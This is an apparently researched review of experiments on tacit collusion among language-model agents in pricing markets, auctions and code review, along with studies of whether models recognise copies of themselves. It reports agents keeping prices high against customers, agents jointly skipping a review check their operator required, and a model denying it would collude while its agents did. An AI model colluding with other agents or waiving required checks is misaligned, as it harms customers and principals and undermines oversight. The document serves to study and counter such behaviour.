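The effect of punishment is harder to see than in the Q-learning experiments. When a rival changed its price, an agent's next price moved by about 10% of that change under the profit-focused prompt and about 2% under the other prompt. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The scheme is mild, though ordinary price movements are a weaker test of punishment than a forced price cut.

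Expecting a price war could deter an agent from cutting its price, even if no price war ever happens. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with one sentence, such as advice to avoid steep price drops that might start a price war, and had the agent choose a price again.

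Over 3,024 trials, the inserted warnings about price wars raised the price by an average of 0.039. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so deleting the notes can't by itself explain the rise. This is good evidence that concern about price wars contributes to high prices, but the effect is modest, at less than a tenth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices.

The agents also did not respond to impatience as the theory predicts. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. But the instruction gave no value for δ, and even a seller with a δ of 0.99 prefers earlier profit, so a perfectly rational agent might also have ignored the instruction.

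In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and the average profit gives an index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, still priced above the competitive level, but by less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

Buying agents can also collude without an agreement, by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, in an auction where the highest bidder pays its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. Agents told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average profit of 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often. Here the seller lost, but the colluding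 agents were again on the same side of the market.

### High prices that serve nobody

Lee's experiments with language models give new support to the objection about faulty learning. In some of them, all four sellers used the same inexpensive model with little or no reasoning. The average index was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for a small DeepSeek model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano.

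The GPT-5 nano agents were not competing, and prices in 14 of their 20 markets drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stuck at 3.00, where each seller earns about 0.034, less than half its profit under full competition. The Gemini agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The agents' cooperation left customers paying more and principals earning less.

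Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Copies of the same model thus shared a prior about the opening price. Copies that open at the same price have already solved part of the coordination problem, whether or not the price is a good one.

Even the profitable markets don't fit the theory of punishment very well. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini agents cut their own price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. These rates include markets that mixed different models. An undercutter would often have escaped immediate punishment, yet the agents rarely changed their prices. But a one-cent cut may not be worth responding to, so these rates don't show how the agents would have reacted to a drop to 1.60.

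Mentions of price wars also don't track collusion across models. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude agents in 4%, but the Claude markets were much more collusive. Fish and colleagues' finding about GPT-4 may not extend to other models. For some of them, prices could be high mostly because the agents start at the same point and then change little.

### When buyers can push back

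In all these pricing markets, a formula represents the customers, so they can't bargain. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used agents for the buyers as well as the sellers. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, which puts the competitive price at $90. Over 30 rounds, the sellers posted asking prices, the buyers posted bids, and a trade took place when a bid reached an asking price.

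The sellers' agents, which ran on GPT-4.1, kept their asking prices above $90 when they could message each other. Without messages, their asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds, although their private reasoning still showed some inclination to coordinate.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $451 |
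| Sellers cannot send messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages, plus pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |

The profit estimates give no sign that sellers gained from higher prices, but they are imprecise and their ranges overlap, so they don't establish that messages reduced profits. Many buyers apparently refused to pay, since dividing each profit by the average margin over $80 suggests about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

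In the pressure condition, the chief executive's message warned the agents that management was scoring the average price of their completed trades and would decommission those with poor margins. The agents got a high average price, but they must have completed only around 23 trades. A principal who rewards price instead of profit can end up with an agent that colludes at the principal's own expense.

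Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reports an experiment in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

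Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion but gives no price levels for the version without a channel. Sellers with identical costs and similar goods would also match prices under fierce competition, only at a lower level, so matching alone can't distinguish collusion from competition. It does show that agents can coordinate on an exact price using only a public price list.

### What changes between a buyer and a seller

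The threat of a price war protects the higher profits that all the sellers earn. When a buyer and a seller bargain only over price, any change that helps one hurts the other, so the laptop sale has no equivalent of the monopoly price.

Agents representing opposing parties would also need to expect to deal with each other again, and in a one-off sale the discount factor δ is zero. Even when the same principals meet again, a new copy of the agent with an empty context has no record of the last deal. The pricing agents, by contrast, had a record of past prices, and most also had their own notes.

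Where a buyer and a seller do trade regularly and their agents keep records, the mechanism could sustain openness instead of a high price. Suppose the two firms trade a laptop every month. If both agents reveal what their principals want, they include the fast delivery and each side gains $250. If one agent conceals while the other is open, the first gains $350 and the second $150. Once trust has broken down, they omit the delivery and each gains $200. The condition from the pricing market then gives

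δ ≥ (350 − 250) ÷ (350 − 200) ≈ 0.67

Two firms that trade every month should meet this condition easily. They would be cooperating tacitly in the full sense, with a temptation to defect and a punishment for defecting, and both principals would benefit. For the same mechanism to work against the principals, the agents would have to value something their principals don't, such as a quick and friendly agreement.

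Other findings apply more directly to agents representing opposing parties because they do not depend on a shared gain or on future dealings between the agents. Copies of the same model can open at an identical price, stay near it out of inertia, and shift it in response to an innocuous phrase in the prompt, even if neither knows that the other is a copy.

Seller collusion can also make a loyal buyer's agent look disloyal. Suppose four sellers of identical laptops would each accept $600, but their agents all run on one model and hold out for $950. The buyer's agent has no better offer, so it pays $950, although competition would have brought the price close to $600. If the buyer's agent also runs on that model, the sale will look as if one copy had favoured another. Replacing it with an agent from a different provider would do little to lower the price, because the collusion is among the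 sellers.

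## Whether mixing models or forbidding collusion lowers prices

Most early pricing experiments ran every seller on the same program or model, so the results could not show whether the sellers colluded because they were identical or whether each might have kept its prices high against any rival. If being identical is the cause, regulators could lower prices by requiring sellers to use different pricing tools, and a buyer would have a reason to avoid agents from the seller's provider.

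### Eleven mixtures of four models

Lee tested the effect of mixing models in the four-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The sellers ran on cheap models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Four markets each used a single model, six had two sellers on one model and two on another, and one had a seller on each of the four. Lee ran each of these 11 markets 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50.

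In the table, the same-model average is what the index would be if mixing models only averaged the indexes of the single-model markets. A run is stable if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Same-model average | Stable runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
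| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

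Mixing models alone did not significantly lower collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed runs and 0.40 in single-model runs, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The most collusive market mixed Gemini with Claude.

The effect depended on which models Lee mixed. Gemini opens at 3.00, higher than the others, and cuts its price quickly for about 30 periods before almost stopping. Market prices then tend to stay near that level, so Gemini's high start keeps every seller's price high. DeepSeek sellers often undercut each other a cent at a time, and half of their single-model runs ended near the Nash price, but they reached an index of 0.87 when competing with Gemini. Claude opens lower, at 2.50, and also nearly stops changing its price after 30 periods, but DeepSeek rivals pull the price down before that happens.

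Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the Nash price. This result is not very secure. On Lee's main test, the difference is significant before correcting for the seven mixtures tested (p = 0.017) but not after (p = 0.117). On a second test, which compares the ranks of the runs, it is barely significant after the correction (p = 0.049).

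This market is also the only one of the 11 in which no seller faces a copy of itself. In the two-model markets, each seller has one copy among its three rivals, so Lee's results don't rule out that a single copy is enough to support collusion. But the fully mixed market also contains GPT-5 nano, and every market that combined GPT with Claude or DeepSeek had an index near zero. Lee did not test a market that mixed three models without GPT. Among the markets without GPT, the three mixed ones averaged 0.66, slightly more than the 0.58 average of the three single-model ones.

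GPT sellers also kept prices from settling in most runs. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers were stable, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. GPT agents moved a little towards their rivals' prices in every period and the rivals responded, so prices kept changing. Without GPT, mixtures were about as stable as single-model markets (50 of 60 runs, against 52 of 60), so different models evidently don't need to share a decision rule to settle on a price.

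### The leader earns less than its followers

A model that raises the market price doesn't necessarily earn the most from it. When two sellers used Gemini and two used DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. DeepSeek's six-cent lower price drew enough customers to give it an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, Gemini earned more in one, and they tied in five.

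The gap lasted because Gemini sellers rarely responded when rivals undercut them once the market had settled. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee compares this with the economic theory of price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and loses sales to rivals that charge slightly less.

A Gemini seller's principal might see this as a failure, but could be worse off in an all-DeepSeek market. Sellers there had an index of only 0.24, compared with 0.59 for Gemini as leader. But Lee always changed the models of at least two sellers at a time, so the results don't show what a single seller would gain or lose by switching.

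Adding a second model to a market can leave customers worse off. On a scale where 0 is customers' surplus under monopoly and 1 is their surplus at the Nash price, customers got 0.21 when all four sellers ran on Claude, −0.01 when two of the four ran on Gemini instead, and 0.94 when all four ran on different models. A rule requiring at least two providers in a market could therefore hurt customers.

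Lee used the cheapest models with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger ones. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also reports large differences among nine model families in markets with two sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the Nash level in over 98% of rounds, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that stressed competition, priced below cost in most runs.

### Patience, information and size

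Sellers can also differ in their goals and information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately in a market with two sellers, where the Nash price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. The main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run stopped once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a discount factor of 0, so that only the current period counted for the impatient ones.

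| Sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one larger and one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

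In theory, one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion, because the threat of a price war won't deter it from undercutting. In practice, the price fell only about halfway to the Nash price. In a typical run, the patient seller held its price at around $1.65. Under the demand formula, a rival that cares only about today's profit then earns the most by charging about $1.55, which is still above the Nash price.

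Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion, but their results don't show that the difference itself has an effect. The mixed pair's 10% is close to the average of the two matched pairs, 22% and 0%, so the price seems to have been lower because one seller was impatient.

Missing data should matter because a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. Suppose the rival detects a cut with probability ρ. The condition for keeping the price high becomes

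δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ [deviation profit − collusive profit + ρ × (collusive profit − Nash profit)]

With two sellers, the threshold discount factor is about 0.4 if the rival notices every price cut, 0.57 if it notices half of them, and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. The agents' discount factor is 0.95, so the theory would allow collusion even when the rival notices only one cut in ten.

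A typical run suggests a simpler explanation, that a seller can't follow a price increase it cannot see. The seller without data chose $1.60 and stayed there. Its rival tried $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55. Keppo and colleagues did not test two sellers who both lacked data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of having less information.

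Mixing model sizes made almost no difference to the final price, although the mixed pair took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held a steady price while the smaller one experimented and then began to follow. The larger model ended at $1.75 and the smaller at $1.80, so the leader gave up no profit to the follower. Because both models had similar training, this is a weak test of what happens when sellers use different providers.

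The Q-learning result may be weaker evidence for variety than it looks. These pairs never settled in 20 runs, but a mismatch in training could explain much of that. Keppo and colleagues had trained each Q-learning program against another Q-learning program, and *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that collusion between such programs is fragile when one of them meets a new rival. The two figures are also slightly too low for a fair comparison, because they use the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period instead of the average.

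### More copies in one market

Keppo and colleagues also tested additional patient copies of the same model. The average price was $2.00 with three sellers and $1.63 with four. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the lowest final price averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues describe these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, and conclude that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows.

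They measured all three prices against $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. But competition lowers the Nash price as sellers enter, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those figures. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size, and four sellers were about as far above their Nash price as two had been. Collusion still weakened beyond three sellers, but it persisted with five.

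A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini shows why a lower price doesn't always mean less collusion. Two patient copies charged an average of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged that average, they would lose so many customers that their profit would correspond to a collusion index of only 0.14. When one seller was impatient, the average price fell to $2.00, which corresponds to an index of 0.96. By this estimate, the difference in patience reduced the overpricing and brought the sellers close to the monopoly profit.

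### A written ban and an enforced one

If mixing models isn't a dependable remedy, a principal or regulator could forbid collusion instead. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with one backed by penalties. Two firms chose how much of each of two products to make and sell, and the more they made in total, the lower prices were. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition.

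The collusion score ranges from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). It depends on how much more the firms specialise, and how much more one firm dominates each product, than at the Nash equilibrium. Each set of rules had 90 runs, 15 for each pair of models.

| Firms' models | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
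| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

These mixed pairs fill a gap in Lee's experiment because neither firm faces a copy of itself. Without any rule, they averaged 3.22, slightly more than the same-model pairs' 2.98. At least in this market, two firms did not need to share a model to collude.

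The written ban prohibited coordination, market division and holding back output, and warned that decisions might be monitored. It lowered the average score only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.02. GPT-5 Mini's score rose, though this could partly be chance because each figure comes from 15 runs.

In the version with penalties, a separate program checked the firms' output in every round against fixed thresholds. It issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and in a few cases suspended a firm from the market. Each firm could read its own status and how to restore it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterring a firm that cares only about money:

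probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $500 and the monitor detects it half the time, the penalty must be at least $1,000 to offset that gain on average. Under this system, the average score fell to 1.82 and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

The improvement in the score may overstate the benefit to customers. The monitor penalised specialisation and market dominance, which the score also measures, and sent firms notices to diversify. A firm could comply without lowering prices. Penalties reduced the firms' total profit by about 16%, but some of that reduction may be the fines themselves.

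### Why the same model obeyed one ban and not another

Keppo and colleagues also told the agents to avoid collusion. With GPT-5-mini, this cut the average price charged by two patient sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, when a unit cost $1.00 to make. At that price, the sellers' principals would avoid any suspicion of a cartel, but each would earn only about a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition.

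The same model therefore priced near cost under one ban and, if anything, colluded more under another. Differences between the games probably explain much of this. Charging less is an obvious way to avoid collusion for an agent that only sets a price. A firm that makes two products has an ordinary reason to concentrate on the one that costs it less to make, and may not regard this as dividing the market. The written ban in *Institutional AI* also told each firm to choose the quantities "that maximise YOUR firm's profit", which a firm could take as permission to carry on. Keppo and colleagues ran their version only five times per condition.

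Less direct wording also has uneven effects. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, a prompt that stressed competition cut GPT-5's upper-quartile collusion score (the level a quarter of its rounds exceeded) from 1.02 to 0.48, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's median score stayed above 1 with either prompt.

A principal can't find out whether a model will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not and that this was illegal and unethical. Yet in their experiments, agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices above the competitive level. The answer may have been sincere, in whatever sense applies to a model, because an agent can avoid price wars without classifying this as collusion.

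### Collusion that outlasts its cause

Removing a colluder, or the reward for colluding, might work better than a ban. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this outside a market, with two agents that check each other's computer code. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The log is always too long for the messages they can send, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. But the agents earn points for correct verdicts, and most of the work is sound, so accepting it earns more points than rejecting it.

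Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. This is closer to collusion against principals than to seller collusion, because the agents jointly waive a check that their operator asked for. It is a mild form, since the agents could not have satisfied the rule in any useful way.

For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories in which a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, then continued each one under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

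| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not informed | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents informed | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 points, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine of 10 points and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

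The agents' memory of earlier episodes kept the collusion going after the reward was gone. Pairs that never earned a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start it. Removing only part of the memory often failed to stop the collusion. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding completely, but Gemini pairs still colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek pairs in all of them.

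The size of the fine may explain its weak effect. A correct acceptance earned 10 points, so a fine of 10 only cancelled the gain, leaving a net of zero, the same as for rejecting sound work. By the condition in *Institutional AI*, this fine was right at the threshold for deterrence, whereas the fines in that paper's experiment could take a firm's whole profit.

### Replacing one of the colluders

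Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with one that had no memory. After the reward had stopped, the new agent always rejected, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. It had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and it did so even with a partner it had never dealt with.

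While the reward continued, collusion usually came back even when a fresh agent from a different model replaced one of the colluders. The new pair colluded within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 runs when both agents were fresh and the combinations of models were the same. DeepSeek newcomers joined quickly, but pairs that combined GPT-6-Luna with Gemini resumed collusion in fewer than half of their runs.

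Removing the reason for the collusion ended it at once, without a fine or a new agent. When the agents could send complete logs, the former colluders read them and rejected faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. In a smaller experiment, an auditor asked colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent its full log. None of their 60 answers was a lie, although telling the truth lost the partner points. The agents seem to have shared a habit of ignoring the rule rather than any loyalty to each other.

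These rates may not carry over to prices. Cahyono ran two market experiments, but neither gave a usable test because fresh agents did not start from competitive prices. In one, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and matched the old price. A new agent can therefore copy its predecessor's price without its memory when prices are public.

### Where a shared model still matters

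Sharing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for sellers to collude. Mixed pairs divided markets as readily as copies of the same model did, and four copies of GPT-5 nano could not agree on a profitable price. The larger and smaller DeepSeek models were slower to agree with each other, which suggests that sharing a model may help sellers reach a stable price sooner. Whether the sellers are Claude or DeepSeek models, and whether they are patient or impatient, makes a much larger difference.

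In the laptop market, four sellers' agents run on one model and hold out for $950. Changing the provider for some of them could raise or lower the price. If two switched to a model that starts with a higher asking price and then stops lowering it, the buyer might pay more. A seller who needed cash this week would help the buyer more reliably, because that seller's agent would have a reason to undercut the others.

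The same caution applies to a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. If the seller switches to another provider's agent and the price rises from $800 to $850, the old agent was not necessarily going easy on its copy. The new agent may bargain harder against every opponent, just as Gemini raised prices when paired with either Claude or DeepSeek.

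## Whether a model can tell that the other side is its copy

Copies of a model can share habits without recognizing each other, but a model needs some sign that the other side is its copy to go easy on it deliberately.

### How an agent could find out

The simplest way for a model to learn that the other side is its copy is for someone to tell it. A principal might mention the other side's provider, or a marketplace might show the provider next to each agent's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that similar labels, which call a text the judge's own or someone else's, bias the model's verdict in both directions.

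The counterpart can also identify itself, as happened before the *Project Deal* message about "a fellow Claude". Anthropic reports that an employee had told one agent it could buy something for under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that it was Claude, so the seller's agent, which welcomed the sale, did not have to work this out. The exchange is not evidence of a worse deal, because it includes no asking price and every agent in that market was a Claude model, so there is no sale to a different model to compare it with.

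An agent's statements about itself are weak evidence. In the same marketplace, another agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. A counterpart that wanted easier terms could also falsely claim to be a copy.

If nobody discloses which model the other side uses, the agent can judge only from the messages. It might recognise its own style in the word choice and punctuation, or agree with the counterpart's reasoning so often that it concludes the two are alike.

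*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to recognition by agreement. Five models read another model's answers and explanations on four sets of questions and rated how similar that model was to themselves, without seeing their own answers. The ratings were high on all four sets, even Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' actual answers often differed. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged, and they fell when the models saw only the answers, without the explanations. Models apparently rate good reasoning as similar to their own whoever wrote it, so an agent that relied on agreement could easily mistake a rival provider's model for its copy.

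### How researchers measure recognition

Self-recognition tests come in three main formats. In the first, a model sees two texts and picks the one it wrote, so a random guess is right 50% of the time. In the second, it sees one text and says whether it wrote it. In the third, it writes questions meant to identify itself, then tries to pick out its own answer from several. With five answers, a random guess is right 20% of the time.

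Yes-or-no tests are easy to misread. Let p be the share of the test texts that the model wrote, h the share of its own texts that it claims, and f the share of other texts that it wrongly claims. Then

accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

To recognise its own writing, a model must claim a larger share of its own texts (h) than of other texts (f). Accuracy alone doesn't measure this. If the model wrote one text in ten, it can score 90% by always answering no or 10% by always answering yes, but h equals f in both cases.

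In a market, an agent's judgment that it has met a copy is also less reliable when copies are rare. Suppose 30% of counterparts are copies, and the agent correctly identifies 80% of them but mistakes 20% of the others for copies. Out of 100 counterparts, it will identify 24 copies correctly and mistake 14 others for copies, so it will be right only 63% of the time when it thinks it has met a copy.

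A model can also seem to recognize its own text when it is only judging quality. If it always picks the better of two texts when asked which one it wrote, and its own text is better in 70% of the pairs, it scores 70%, well above chance. A weak model whose text is usually worse would score below 50% with the same method. A convincing test therefore needs pairs of equal quality, or pairs in which the model's own text is worse.

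### The first tests disagreed

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models summarise news articles and then try to identify their own summaries. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of people and other models. Fine-tuning made them very good at it. Self-recognition was also correlated with self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own text.

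Davidson and colleagues (2024) tested models with security questions and found no consistent self-recognition. The models chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of its source. The same tendency could explain part of the earlier success with summaries, though a model that is very accurate after fine-tuning is presumably using some other cue.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) summarises a later experiment by Ackerman and colleagues, which suggests that whether a model claims a text as its own depends partly on how inclined it is to make such claims. The chat version of a small Llama model recognised its own text on a range of tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. The researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make it claim or disown any text.

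Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the disagreement in *Know Thyself?* by testing ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model then judged all of them.

| Result | 100-word texts | 500-word texts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when asked "did you write this?" | 82.1% | 72.3% | 90% for always answering no |
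| Accuracy when choosing the author from a list of ten | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10% for guessing |
| Choices that named a GPT or Claude model | 94.0% | 97.7% | 40% of texts came from them |

The models did worse on longer texts, even though these contain more clues. Several almost never said they had written a text, while GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of all the texts it saw. GPT-4.1 always named itself when choosing from the list, so it was right about every text it had written without distinguishing them from the others.

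The guesses bunched around GPT and Claude because the models, in their reasoning, treated these as the top models and credited them with the better writing, which is again a judgement of quality. GPT-5 once declined to claim a text because it was uncertain. Another time, it reasoned that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet and so wasn't real. A model's training data mostly predates its release, so the model has had little chance to learn what its own writing looks like.

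### Current models recognise the provider

Models have since become much better at naming the provider behind a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), 34 models from 11 companies wrote 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then named the developer and exact model behind each text, without a list to choose from.

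| Model judging | Right provider, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right provider, its own texts | How often right when naming its own provider | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | wrote none | 51% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 84% | 42% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 87% | 72% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 71% | 14% | 0.1% |
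| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0% | – | 0.0% |

The ability appears to be a general skill at recognizing writing styles, with no special insight into the model's own writing. Argon attributed all of GPT-6.1 Sol's texts to OpenAI, while Sol itself did so for only 71% of them. Opus 5.5 attributed texts by older Claude models to Anthropic at least 98% of the time, but did so less often for its own texts. It never named the exact model for any text from the 24 models released in 2026, including itself. However, the models were asked who wrote each text, and a model might do better if asked directly whether it was the author.

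Knowing the provider could be enough for an agent inclined to favour any Claude model, but the agent would sometimes favour the wrong counterpart. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the developers trained those models on Claude's outputs. Because of such errors, Fable 5.2 was right only about half the time when it named Anthropic. It never mistook an OpenAI or Google text for a Claude one, so its Anthropic guesses would be far more reliable in a market with only those three providers.

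Bargaining messages are also much shorter than these texts, which had a median length of about 870 words for news and 2,000 for stories. Only 29 of the 973 texts from the three big providers had fewer than 500 words, while a bargaining message might have 30. An agent that has to talk like a cowboy will also lose some of its usual style.

Weak clues that the other side is a copy can add up over the many messages of a negotiation. Suppose a copy would be 1.3 times as likely as another model to write each message. After ten independent messages, the odds of facing a copy would rise by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, which turns an initial 30% chance into 86%. The true gain would be smaller, because one agent's messages tend to repeat the same clues.

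A model's internal activity may hold information that its answers don't reveal. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier could use this activity to tell a model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. But the classifier may only have been distinguishing AI writing from human writing, and its success does not mean that the model itself uses this information.

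*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes another mechanism, in which a model checks whether a text matches what it intended to write. This might help an agent recognise its own earlier messages, but it would not obviously help it recognise a copy's messages, because the copy formed its intentions in a separate context.

To recognise a copy by its behaviour, a model must also know how its own behaviour differs from that of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models' predictions about their own behaviour fitted smaller models about as well as they fitted the models that made them. The frontier models seemed to be predicting how AI assistants behave in general.

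### Recognising a conversation partner

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested a situation closer to that of a negotiating agent. They asked nine models, all now old, from five families to identify a partner's family from its responses. The models were best at recognizing their own family. On mathematical solutions, for example, GPT models identified other GPT models with an F1 score of 0.37, which combines the share of GPT texts that a model identifies with the share of its "GPT" answers that are right.

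That score could reflect little more than a tendency to name one's own model family. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so if each model supplied the same number of texts, always answering "GPT" would give an F1 score of about 0.36. Accuracy was 33.8% for partners released before the judging model's training data ended and 14.9% for later ones, which is another sign that recognition depends on having been trained on a model's output.

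Most of these tests used a single response, but Choi and colleagues also had models hold a casual conversation over several turns. That is the closest any of these studies comes to bargaining, but neither side had anything to gain or lose. None of the studies asked an agent in the middle of a negotiation who it thought the other side was.

### Preferring one's own text

Recognising a text is different from favouring it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used reading-comprehension questions with known answers to study how the two are connected. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an answer and gave a reason, then judged their own response against another model's. Mahbub and Feng looked at cases where exactly one response was correct, and called self-preference harmful when the judge picked its own incorrect response.

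In a separate prompt, the judges had to pick which response they had written. They were much more likely to favour a wrong response that they picked as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation doesn't prove that recognition caused the preference, since rating a response as correct may lead a judge both to favour it and to pick it as its own.

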